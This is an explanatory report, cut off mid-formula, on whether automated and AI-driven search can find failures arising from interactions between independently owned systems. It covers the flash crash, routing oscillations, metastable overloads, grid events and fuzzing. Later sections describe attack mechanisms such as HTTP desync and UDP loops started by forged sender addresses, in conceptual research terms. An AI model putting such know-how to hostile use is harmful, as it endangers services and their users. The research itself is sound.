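# Can AI Search Find Failures That Span Many Independently Owned Systems?

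## What counts as a failure across independently owned systems

Power grids, cloud services, stock markets and the internet are systems of systems, which means that different organisations own and run their parts, and each part could work on its own. Some of their failures arise from how the parts interact, even when every part works as designed. Engineers call these emergent failures. An automated search program tries many inputs, faults or actions and uses the results to choose what to try next. Whether such a search, with or without AI agents, can find emergent failures before they happen depends a good deal on what counts as one.

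### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost roughly 1,000 points between 2:41 and 2:45 p.m. and regained most of them in the next quarter of an hour. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51 in four minutes. No news explained these price changes, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin point out in *The Flash Crash* (2016).

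Staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, attributed the crash to an already nervous market and one very large order. A fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index. The sale was worth about $4.1 billion and took about 20 minutes, according to FOW's trade press report *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. High-speed trading programs at other firms then reacted to the sale and to one another.

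*Large-Scale Complex IT Systems*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, opens with the crash as an example of a failure without a software bug. The trading programs belonged to competing firms that guarded their information and could change their programs without consulting anyone, so no one could see what the programs would do together. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2011) gives this reading some support. It examines transaction records for the E-mini from that day and the three days before, and finds that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The finding covers only one market and one class of trader, but it is fairly direct evidence that the system failed while parts of it behaved as usual.

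Much of the rest is in dispute. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, replied that the fund's orders were legitimate and made up only 1.3% of that day's volume, in a statement reprinted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). In 2015 US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of helping to cause the crash by "spoofing", or placing large sell orders he intended to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the market price as his had little or no relation to the price movements that followed. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and find the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data.

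Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of trades in a large index fund reached the market later and later as prices fell. The recovery began just after the delay reached 90 seconds and the late reports started to carry a "delayed" label. They do not know whether the delay was a symptom or a cause of the crash. If it was a cause, the crash looks somewhat more like a fault in one part than the usual account suggests.

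Bart Zhou Yueshen, a finance professor who studied the crash with Albert Menkveld, gives another explanation in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. Traders who buy in one market and sell in another normally keep prices in line, but that activity broke down before the crash. The big seller supposed to have caused the crash was a victim of this breakdown. It made most of its trades afterward and, by Yueshen's estimate, lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million as a result.

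The argument may never be settled, because no one can rerun that afternoon's trading and the firms' algorithms are private. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, classify the crash as explainable in principle but not explained in practice. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find such failures in advance, since the investigators already knew that one had occurred and when.

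### Owners and systems of systems

The usual definition of a system of systems comes from Maier's *Architecting principles for systems‐of‐systems* (1998). It has two tests, which Sommerville restates in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*. The parts must be operationally independent, meaning they can work and provide a useful service outside the whole. They must also be managerially independent, meaning separate organisations manage them under their own policies and rules.

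A modern car fails both tests, however many computers it contains, because its braking system is no use by itself and one manufacturer decides how everything fits together. A stock market passes both, and so does a national railway together with the power grid that supplies it.

Managerial independence makes these failures hard to look for. An owner is the organisation that runs a part and can inspect and change it. A system of systems has several owners, and none of them can run, inspect or change the whole. Maier allowed for degrees of independence, from "directed" systems built for a purpose to "virtual" ones with no central authority or agreed purpose. The markets of 2010 were virtual. *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* calls them a "coalition of systems" and notes that members of a coalition may be hostile to each other and still have to cooperate.

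### Emergent failure

An emergent failure is a failure of the whole that arises from interactions between its parts, even though each part behaves as its owner intended. Naghshbandi, Varga and Dolan (2020) use much the same definition in *Review of emergent behaviours of systems comparable to infrastructure systems*, where the system of systems fails even though the individual systems do not, although they may perform below their best.

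This leaves out outages of a supplier that many others depend on, and bugs inside one part that its owner could in principle have found alone, though both can look similar from outside. In May 1998, for example, the satellite Galaxy IV rotated out of position, and over 80% of US pagers stopped working, card payments failed and hospitals could not page their doctors. The damage affected many owners and surprised most of them, but it came from a single broken satellite. Either kind of fault can set off a cascade, a chain in which one failure or overload causes the next, without the interactions being at fault. The boundary is not settled. Naghshbandi and colleagues treat "common mode" failures, where many parts share one weakness, as a weak and predictable sort of emergent failure.

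Jeffrey Mogul's *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* collects early examples. Most concern operating systems and networks that became slow or unfair without breaking outright, such as routers that synchronized with one another. Rushby observes in *On Emergent Misbehavior* that these failures can only be described in terms of the whole system. For example, nothing in the description of a single car corresponds to a traffic jam.

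Rushby is sceptical of the word "emergent" all the same. Asking whether such failures are emergent or just unexpected, he answers "probably the latter", and he traces them to ignorance of two main sorts. Sometimes engineers verify every property they thought of and the system fails on one they did not. Sometimes they overlook an interaction. Suppose they have shown that components A and B together guarantee property P, and that A and C together guarantee Q. In symbols:

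A ∥ B ⊢ P and A ∥ C ⊢ Q

It does not follow that A ∥ B ∥ C ⊢ P. C may disrupt the interaction between A and B, causing P to fail even though A and B are working correctly and C satisfies Q.

Kopetz and colleagues prefer to define emergence without reference to surprise. They call a phenomenon emergent if explaining it takes concepts that do not apply to the parts in isolation. Their example is deadlock in a booking system where one type of process locks the payment record and then the seat record, and another type locks them in the opposite order. Each type runs flawlessly on its own. When both types run together, eventually two processes each hold the record the other is waiting for, and both halt forever. Deadlock is emergent under this definition even though computer scientists have understood it fully since about 1970.

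Rushby's view is the encouraging one for automated search, because if these failures come from ignorance, looking harder should help. Even "weak emergence", the philosophers' term for behaviour that can be worked out only by simulating the whole system, is no great obstacle to a program that can run the simulation thousands of times. The only failures search could not find would come from behaviour that no knowledge of the parts and their interactions could predict, and it is not clear that any engineered system behaves like that.

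### Eight cases from infrastructure

Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020) reviewed real cases at the request of the National Infrastructure Commission, which advises the UK government. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, they started with sixteen events and kept eight, preferring those that crossed between sectors.

| Event | How trouble crossed between sectors | What Carhart and colleagues find emergent |
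|---|---|---|
| Howard Street tunnel fire, Baltimore, 2001 | A freight train fire broke a water main and melted internet cables | Links that existed only because the assets lay close together |
| Northeast blackout, US and Canada, 2003 | Loss of power stopped water pumps, trains and fuel supply | Mostly behaviour within the power system |
| Buncefield explosion, England, 2005 | An oil depot fire cut fuel to Heathrow and damaged a data centre | Panic buying of petrol |
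| Gloucestershire floods, 2007 | Flooding closed roads and cut off treated water | Earlier flood defences may have made the floods worse |
| Superstorm Sandy, New York, 2012 | Power cuts hampered pumping; fuel shortages slowed repair crews | Loops in which each loss delayed recovery from another |
| Storm Desmond, northern England, 2015 | A flooded substation took out phones and card payments | Local efficiency at the expense of spare capacity |
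| Low-frequency event, Great Britain, August 2019 | A dip in grid frequency stopped trains | Systems mostly worked as intended, with unforeseen results |
| Victoria and London Bridge disruption, December 2019 | A voltage surge shut down rail signalling | No part failed |

Storms, a fire and an explosion started most of these cases, and a lot of equipment broke. Carhart and colleagues acknowledge this and describe several of their own cases as largely ordinary cascades. Only the two cases from 2019 come close to meeting the strict definition.

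In the August event, a lightning strike led to the loss of two power stations, and the grid's frequency fell from 50 hertz to 48.8. Automatic protection disconnected about 1.1 million customers, who all had power again within 45 minutes. The railway kept its supply, but software on certain trains shut them down within a fifth of a second of the frequency passing 49 hertz. Twenty-two of them would not restart until a technician arrived, so the disruption ran into the next day. The rail regulator concluded that the trains had followed their software design, although no one had explicitly intended the result, which would make this an emergent failure. Four months before that conclusion, the train operator had reported that, according to the manufacturer, Siemens, the trains should not have locked permanently, so on its account the failure was at least partly a bug.

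The December case involved the fewest broken parts. Voltage to the signals rose for 20 seconds, and the signalling equipment disconnected itself to avoid damage, as it should. The backup supplies were there to cover a loss of power, which never happened, so they stayed idle and trains stopped for an hour. Yet the case is also one of the least surprising. Carhart and colleagues doubt that it rises above "very weak emergence", since anyone might have anticipated a voltage surge, though they also warn that hindsight makes every such event look more predictable than it was. The absence of a broken part is a more useful criterion than surprise for judging a search, because surprise depends on the observer.

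### Trials, a system to run them on, and an oracle

An automated search has three parts. The first is a generator, which produces the trials. These might be inputs to a program, combinations of power line outages or the actions of an AI agent. The second is what the trials run on, which can be the real system, a laboratory copy or a model. The third is the oracle, the rule for deciding whether an observed result is a failure.

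The August 2019 event shows how a search can generate the right events and still miss the failure. Suppose someone had searched a model of the British grid, and the generator had produced exactly that lightning strike and the loss of those two power stations. The model would have shown the frequency dipping and returning to normal in under four minutes. An oracle based on the grid's own rules could well have passed the trial, since National Grid's initial investigation found that the incident had gone in line with the design and the grid code. The stranded trains would not have appeared in the results. To include them, the searcher would have needed the shutdown settings of another company's trains and an oracle that counts a stranded passenger as a failure.

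Ordinary software testing compares a program with its specification, a statement of what it should do, and counts any departure as a failure. *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* argues that coalitions of independently owned systems have no such specification, and that what one user experiences as a failure may not affect another. It proposes estimating the probability that the whole keeps a few essential properties, such as safety, instead of asking whether it is correct. Someone still has to choose these properties, and may omit an important one that, in Rushby's phrase, "we didn't think about".

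Failure is hard to define in markets because prices are supposed to fall sometimes. An oracle that compared opening and closing prices would have missed most of what happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Message traffic would also have been a poor guide. Aldrich and colleagues compared the crash with 9 August 2011, the exchange's busiest day for messages up to then, when traffic spiked higher but there was no flash crash. Deadlock is much easier to identify as a failure, since a program that has halted forever has failed by anyone's standard. Search should therefore do best when failure is this easy to recognize, more because of the oracle than because the search is clever.

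### Three levels of achievement

"The search found a failure" can describe achievements of very different difficulty. The easiest is rediscovery, which means finding a failure that somebody already knew about, such as a historical accident or a flaw that test designers planted. Rediscovery is a sensible check that the method works, but people who know the answer tend to build models that contain it. For example, Aldrich and colleagues' simulation can produce a flash crash from a large sell order in a market with too few long-term investors, but they built it after the real crash and say that it is not the only possible explanation.

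Finding a failure that nobody knew about in a test system is harder than finding a known one. No one can have steered the search towards it, so the result is much stronger evidence about the method. But the test system is a model, and the failure may depend on a simplification that the real parts do not share.

The hardest task is to find an unknown failure that spans real systems run by separate organisations, and to confirm that it could happen there. A searcher who suspects such a failure usually has access to one part at most, and the owners of the other parts may not want to let an outsider look. Short of waiting for the failure to happen, confirming it requires several owners to cooperate at once.

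## How parts that work correctly can fail together

Parts that all work as intended can still make the whole system fail in at least four ways. They can synchronise, follow policies that cannot all be satisfied, sustain an overload after its original cause has gone, or all respond to one event in the same way. Engineers have studied each of these mechanisms closely, so a search for emergent failures can start from them. However, the documented cases do not fit the mechanisms neatly, and several happened inside a single organisation, where somebody could in principle see the whole system.

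### Timers that fall into step

Routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks, regularly send each other messages about which destinations they can reach. After a restart at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in 1988, the routers on a local network began sending these messages at different moments, each once every two minutes. Within hours, they were all sending them at the same time.

*The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) uses a simple model to explain how routers can end up sending their messages at almost the same time. When a router's timer goes off, the router prepares and sends its message. It also handles any messages that arrive from other routers while it is busy, and only then sets its timer for the next round. Suppose each message takes 0.11 seconds to handle, as in the paper's simulations, and two routers' timers go off 0.05 seconds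 apart. Each router has two messages to handle, its own and the other's, and both routers finish 0.22 seconds after the first timer went off. They then set their timers at the same moment and start the next round almost together.

A group of synchronized routers also grows by picking up others. In a group of ten, each router must process ten messages before it can reset its timer, so the group's cycle is about a second longer than a lone router's. The group therefore sends its messages slightly later each round, until it coincides with the lone router, which then joins it. Drifting by a second every two minutes, the group reaches the lone router within a few hours.

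Small random variations in the timers counteract this synchronisation and can break up a synchronised group. Floyd and Jacobson found that adding a single router can abruptly switch traffic from completely unsynchronised to completely synchronised. Routers at the research centre Xerox PARC needed about 0.3 seconds to process a message, and by the paper's analysis they would have had to vary their timers by at least a second to prevent synchronisation. Because the change is so abrupt, a search on a test network with one router fewer than the real one might find nothing.

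The log of any one router would show a message every two minutes, just as its owner configured it. To see the problem, someone has to compare the timing in several routers' logs or watch the cable they share. At Berkeley that was easy, since one laboratory ran the whole network. The evidence for harm between separately owned networks is weaker. In 1992, at least 3% of the test packets that Floyd and Jacobson sent to Harvard and MIT were lost, and in the run they plotted, the losses came every 90 seconds. Routers at a regional network were failing to forward traffic while they processed large routing updates. Some people suspected synchronisation there too, but Floyd and Jacobson report no direct evidence of it.

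### Policies that cannot all be satisfied

The internet's networks use a shared protocol, BGP, to tell their neighbours which destinations they can reach. Each network chooses among the available routes by its own policy, which may favour a longer route because it costs less. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) showed in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* that under some combinations of these policies, the routes can never settle.

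In the simplest example, networks A, B and C all want to reach a destination D. Each has a direct route, but A would rather go through B, B through C, and C through A, as long as that neighbour is using its own direct route. Suppose all three start on their direct routes.

1. A switches to the route through B.
2. B switches to the route through C. Since B no longer goes direct, A has to return to its own direct route.
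3. C switches to the route through A, so B has to return to its direct route.
4. A switches to the route through B again, and C has to return to its direct route. The routes are now as they were after step 1, and the cycle repeats for ever.

Griffin and colleagues call a circle of preferences like this a "dispute wheel". They proved that if a set of policies contains no dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable set of routes, the protocol always reaches it, and routes still settle after any combination of links fails. If there is a dispute wheel, the outcome is less certain. One of their examples has a stable solution but can oscillate for an arbitrarily long time before reaching it. Another is stable until one particular link fails, and then never settles.

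This is an unusually good starting point for a search because the mathematics defines an exact pattern to look for. But looking for it requires every network's routing policies, and Griffin and colleagues note that networks do not widely share theirs or publish only incomplete versions. Even with complete information, deciding whether a stable set of routes exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

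It is also hard to say how often this happens on the real internet. In 2002 Griffin and colleagues did not know whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability that people had observed. *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) Persistent Route Oscillation Condition* (McPherson, Gill and colleagues, 2002) described endless oscillations that operators did see. These arose among the routers of a single network that took conflicting hints from two or more neighbours about where to hand over traffic. In *Survey on IBGP persistent route oscillation problem*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, McPherson (2002) mentioned knowing of "more than a few" cases.

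More recent evidence is not quite conclusive either. *Astragalus* (2026), which presents a tool for repairing network configurations, describes an incident in which two newly added switches made routes flap across three "autonomous systems", the units between which BGP operates. But one company can run several autonomous systems, so this may not have been a clash between owners. In *Making BGP-4 More Efficient and Oscillation-Free*, Nickel, Rieger and colleagues ran the example of three networks around a fourth on widely used routing software, and it oscillated indefinitely. This confirms the mechanism in real software, but the network was emulated and its policies were chosen to conflict.

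Traffic can also settle on the wrong route. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005) gives the example of a company with a main link from one provider and a backup link from another. When the main link breaks, traffic moves to the backup as planned. When the main link comes back, some of the traffic stays on the backup, because a more distant network has meanwhile learned the backup route from one of its own customers, and it prefers customers' routes to those from other networks. To get that traffic back, the company has to shut down a working backup link.

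In both cases, an operator checking its own records would see a neighbour's routes come and go, or traffic arriving on an unexpected link, while its own routers followed its policy correctly. The cause is in the policies of networks that may be several steps away. Griffin and Huston conclude that no single operator has enough local information to identify the cause or fix it.

"Protocol resonance" does not appear to have a settled technical meaning. IWL's *Avoiding Internet Timer Synchronization*, a vendor's page, uses "resonance" loosely for timers that become synchronised. Synchronised timers and endlessly changing routes are the nearest phenomena that engineers have defined and studied, but neither depends on resonance in the physical sense, which is a strong response to a push at the right frequency.

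### Overloads that outlive their cause

A metastable failure is an overload that feedback sustains after the original trigger is gone. Bronson and colleagues described the idea in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), using cases from years of running large systems. The feedback often comes from retries. When a request gets no answer, most software sends it again. This is sensible if the network lost a message, but it adds load if the service is already overloaded.

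Retries multiply when services depend on one another. Suppose an app calls a front-end service, which calls a back-end service, which queries a database, and each of the three callers makes up to four attempts. If the database keeps failing, the back end queries it four times for every call it receives. The front end makes four such calls for each of the app's four attempts, so one tap by a user can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 queries to the database. A healthy database would receive only one, so the extra load arrives when the database is least able to handle it. Each caller's owner sees a modest limit of four attempts in its own settings, while the database's owner sees the extra queries but may not be able to tell 64 attempts at one task from the tasks of 64 customers.

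*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) simulates how such an overload becomes permanent. The simulated server can handle 35 requests per time step. Clients send 30 new requests per step and resend any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. After a short surge, the server uses its spare capacity to clear the backlog. A longer surge can leave well over 140 requests in the queue. The server needs four steps to handle 140 requests, so new ones wait longer than that and clients send each of them at least twice. The server then receives 60 or more requests per step, which is more than it can handle, so the queue keeps growing even though clients are sending no more new requests than they did before the surge.

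In this simulation, the actions of both sides are meant to aid recovery. The clients resend requests to get an answer, and the server works through its queue in order, including repeats of requests it has already answered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues define the underlying fault as a cycle in which parts that would each stabilise on their own keep destabilising each other. They criticise earlier work for describing only the symptoms, and cite a large gaming platform with a different symptom, where the number of active servers kept oscillating. The distinction matters for repair because operators usually respond to a retry storm by turning customers away, but in the simulated case it is enough for the server to handle new requests before repeated ones.

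Such failures happen in practice. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, drawn from hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over the previous decade were metastable. The reports often lacked detail, so Huang and colleagues used their own judgement about what counted and marked several cases as only plausible. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, including bugs, so a broken part often starts a metastable failure even though the failure may continue without one.

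AWS's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 fits that description. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a bug in the software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Two copies of an updating program ran at very different speeds. The slow one overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one, and the fast one then deleted the old set as out of date. This left DynamoDB with no address, so new connections to it failed.

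Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but a second problem had built up by then. Another AWS system keeps track of the company's physical servers by holding a lease on each one and renewing it every few minutes. Many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable, and the system tried to re-establish them all. There were so many that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and it matches the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after the original fault was gone. The engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart machines to empty the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

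A smaller loop followed in the load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. Their health checks alternated between failing and passing on healthy machines whose network settings had not yet arrived. These changing results put more load on the checking system and slowed it down. The slowdown triggered automation that removed still more capacity, until engineers switched the automation off.

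Every part that failed belonged to Amazon, so this was not strictly a failure across owners, although it affected many of them. A customer who tried to start a new server during the lease problem would have seen an "insufficient capacity" error, which suggests a shortage of machines. The servers existed, but AWS's management system could not assign them. Only AWS could see that, and even with access to all the queues involved, AWS needed nearly two hours to find a remedy that worked.

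### Many owners with the same response

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States. Within 82 seconds, roughly 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand had left the grid. The grid operators had not expected this, and their equipment had not disconnected any customers. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs the event and was published by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. PJM, the regional grid operator, places the event in the zone of the Virginia utility Dominion.

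Faults on power lines are often brief, so automatic equipment disconnects a faulty line and then tries to switch it back on. This line's equipment made three attempts from each end. The fault was permanent, and voltage in the region dipped six times, each time for less than a tenth of a second. The protection equipment detected and cleared each one properly.

Data centres have batteries and generators to carry them through such dips, and many return to grid power almost immediately. But some count the dips, and if they detect three within a minute, they typically switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand then left the grid and stayed off for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's repeated attempts to reconnect and the data centres' counting rule.

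Each owner's records would look fine. The utility's would show six faults, all correctly cleared. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at AWS, writes that inside the building such a transfer counts as "a clean success". The problem appears only when someone compares the line's reconnection sequence with the counting rule and adds up how many data centres use that rule. A test that exposed one data centre to a single dip could have missed it, and so could a grid study that simulated a single fault.

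The July 2024 event comes closer to an emergent failure across owners than the Berkeley routers or the AWS outage. Apart from the lightning protection that set it off, the equipment worked as its owners intended. But the event was hardly a failure, because neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and voltage rose enough that operators had to lower it. An oracle based on the grid's safety limits would not have flagged the event.

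On 22 July 2026, PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts after another properly cleared fault in northern Virginia. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. The second disconnection makes this a small cascade, which the 2024 event was not. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes and reports no significant effect on reliability. A larger event that destabilises the grid is still hypothetical.

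People in the industry describe the cause differently. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said after the 2026 event that the data centres were "too sensitive" to voltage. Savalia argues that the 2024 event was caused by a lack of coordination between two protection schemes, and that no individual setting was wrong. They were talking about different events, so both may be right. An owner can find excessive sensitivity by testing one building, but to find a coordination problem the owner also needs to know how the utility reconnects its lines, which Savalia asks utilities to publish. Savalia also blames the industry's habit of copying designs between sites, which made the sites likely to disconnect together.

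### AI agents as interacting parts

The parts in these cases follow fixed rules, such as a timer, a ranking of routes, a limit on retries or a count of three. AI agents, which are programs built on AI models, instead choose their own actions in pursuit of a task. Agents working for different owners can interact in the same markets, booking systems and networks. Applying the four mechanisms to agents gives only hypothetical scenarios. The nearest observed precedent is the flash crash of 2010, though the trading programs involved were not agents in this sense.

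Synchronisation would be the least surprising cause of such failures. Floyd and Jacobson noted peaks in internet traffic as users fetched the latest weather map every hour on the hour, and thousands of agents told to check something at nine o'clock would cause similar peaks. Policies could conflict if two companies' agents shared a delivery schedule and each kept moving the same delivery to suit its own company. Neither agent would have made a mistake, and each company's log would contain a series of reasonable corrections.

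AI agents could make overload from retries less likely or more likely. An agent that gets no answer might infer that the service is overloaded and wait, which a simple retry counter cannot do. It might also rephrase the request, try three other suppliers and ask other agents to help. Nobody could then calculate the total number of requests in advance as 4 × 4 × 4, because no one has set the number of attempts. Waiting could also cause an overload if a great many agents waited ten minutes and then retried at the same time.

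Identical responses are perhaps the most worrying case, because agents with different owners may run on the same underlying model. Data centres became alike as engineers copied designs between sites, but agents built on one model could be alike from the start, and a single update could change the behaviour of all of them on the same day. Owners who chose their agents independently might wrongly believe they had spread their risk. Adding a random delay, which works for routers, would stagger the agents' actions but would not stop them all from deciding to sell.

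Agents are harder to analyse than routers in one way, because no one can read an agent's response to an unfamiliar situation from a settings file, as they can with a counting rule. But they are easier in another, because anyone with access to the model can run many copies of it together and watch what they do. However, each owner may keep its agent's instructions as private as a network's routing policy, and a simulation with the right model and the wrong instructions could easily miss the conflict.

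## Fuzzing programs and the protocols between them

Fuzzing means running software on large numbers of generated inputs to provoke faulty behaviour. It has uncovered tens of thousands of bugs in widely used programs, but nearly every bug lay within a single program. This is largely because the oracle, the check that decides whether a run has failed, usually looks for a crash. Similar searches can find failures between machines with different owners when the oracle compares or pairs programs.

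### Searching by code coverage

Random inputs rarely get far into a program. Suppose a program accepts only files that start with a particular four-byte code, and checks the bytes one at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so blind guessing takes 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, attempts on average. Coverage-guided fuzzing is much faster because it keeps track of which code each input reaches. It repeats four steps:

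1. Take an input from a saved collection and change it slightly.
2. Run the program on the changed input and record which code it reaches.
3. If the input reaches code that no earlier input reached, save it.
4. If the program crashes, report the crash and the input.

An input with the right first byte passes the first check and reaches new code, so the fuzzer saves it and makes further changes to it. If each change replaces one of the four bytes at random, the chance of getting the next byte right is 1 in 4 × 256, or 1 in 1,024, so getting all four right takes about 4,096 attempts. This method fails if the program compares all four bytes at once, because a partly correct guess then reaches no new code. For such cases, fuzzers often use a dictionary of likely values.

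Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source software. By May 2025 it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page.

A fuzzer also needs a fuzz target, a small piece of code that passes inputs to the part of the program under test. In 2023, Google began using language models to write fuzz targets. The Hacker News (2024) reported that these targets covered an extra 370,000 lines of code in 272 projects, and that one exposed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google also warned that reaching a line of code does not prove it free of bugs. The same line may work with one value and fail with another.

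### What language models have added

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, tested how well automated systems could find and repair flaws in open-source software. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. They found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports an average cost of about $152 per task.

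The planted flaws count as rediscovery. The other 18 are stronger evidence, but each was in one project's code.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the language models. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the finalists' code and records and found that most teams combined two methods. The first was ordinary fuzzing, with a model writing some of the starting inputs. In the second, a model read the code, picked out suspicious places and tried to build an input that triggered a flaw there. Several teams passed results between the two, so the fuzzer could start from a model's input that had nearly triggered a flaw.

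A team that relied mainly on conventional fuzzing, with models in a supporting role, earned the second-highest score for proving that flaws existed, with 70.1 points to the winner's 79.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in overall scores to reliability. Two strong systems performed worse after a task that needed about a terabyte of disk space, and a third stopped when its main scheduling machine ran out of memory.

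Models have improved quickly since then. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic has used its Claude models to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities on a large scale.

According to Anthropic's running count (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 that the projects had patched. More than half of the reported flaws had not gone through outside review.

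Finding flaws is therefore no longer the slow part, at least in this kind of software. People still have to check and repair them, and careless use of AI makes that harder. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that in October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its own open-source products through its reward programme, after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers.

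### Why most findings stay inside one program

A crash is a convenient oracle because hardly any program is supposed to crash, so the tester needs no specification. Fuzzers usually add "sanitizers", extra checks that stop a program when it misuses memory, even if it would otherwise keep running. Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge also proved that a flaw existed by supplying an input that made the program crash or otherwise run abnormally.

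But a crash happens in a particular program, whose owner could have found the bug alone and can usually fix it alone. An emergent failure may involve no crash. The synchronised routers at Berkeley did not crash, and nor did the data centres that left the Virginia grid together in July 2024, so a crash oracle would have missed both events.

Language models have loosened this restriction because they can read code and notice that it fails to do its job, even if it never crashes. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites. The library would accept a forged certificate and keep running normally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a fake bank site could then look entirely legitimate.

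That flaw could have affected many owners, but it was in one library, much as the pager outage of 1998 came from one satellite. Each flaw that Anthropic has made public is listed under a single project, and most are memory errors. The Challenge also took each task from one project's code. So findings stay inside one program partly because of the oracle and partly because the people running these searches tend to supply one program at a time. Someone could give a model the code of two programs that communicate and ask where one might misinterpret the other's messages, but these totals don't show how well that would work.

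### Comparing programs that share a protocol

Differential testing gives several implementations the same input and looks for disagreement. Petsios, Tang and colleagues describe it in *NEZHA* as a way to find bugs that cause no crash, using similar programs as oracles for one another. If two programs read the same file differently, at least one may be wrong, and the tester does not need to know the right answer in advance.

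Disagreement between programs is an imperfect oracle. Some differences are harmless because standards often leave room for choice, and programs can also agree because they share a mistake. The data centres that disconnected in July 2024 would probably have passed a differential test, because the problem was that many of them responded in the same way.

When two programs handle the same message, however, their disagreement can be the failure. This happens on the web, where many sites sit behind an intermediary, such as a cache or a content delivery network, that receives visitors' requests and forwards them to the site's own machine, the origin server. Different companies often run the intermediary and the origin server.

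The intermediary may send several visitors' requests along one connection, so both machines have to agree on where each request ends. If they disagree, the origin server can mistake the end of one visitor's request for the start of another's. Both programs keep running, and each interprets the message in an internally consistent way. Security researchers call this an HTTP desync, after the protocol that carries web pages.

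*HDiff* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) presented a partly automated way to search for such differences in meaning. Later, *The Silent Danger in HTTP* (Mu, Chen and colleagues) introduced HDHunter, which combines differential testing with coverage guidance, using the code that each input reaches to select the next inputs. Earlier automatic tools either worked through a dictionary of known cases or fuzzed the programs without information about their internal behavior. HDHunter also tests how programs read responses, which the earlier tools neglected.

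Seeing inside the programs matters because the intermediary's output can look fine even when the origin server misreads it. A researcher can install and watch both programs in a laboratory, but an outsider usually cannot watch the machines behind a real website.

Of the three levels of achievement, a new disagreement found this way counts as an unknown failure in a test system. It is better evidence than most simulations could give, because the laboratory runs the same software as the real web. But it does not show that any two companies run those programs together, or that they use settings that make the disagreement matter.

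### Traffic loops between internet servers

*Loopy Hell(ow)* (Pan, Ascheman and Rossow, 2024), a study from the German information security research centre CISPA, tested real servers to find pairs that would keep answering each other forever. For instance, one server sends an error message, the other replies with its own, and the first replies to that.

These servers use UDP, a protocol that lets a server reply to whatever sender address a message carries without first setting up a connection. An attacker can therefore start a loop by forging that address, and does not have to keep sending traffic. Each packet carries a counter, and routers discard the packet when the counter runs out. This stops a single packet from circulating endlessly, but it does not stop the loop, because every reply is a new packet with a fresh counter.

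The mathematics is short. Write A(x) for the type of message that server A sends when it receives a message of type x, and B(x) for server B's reply. The two can loop if

B(A(x)) = x

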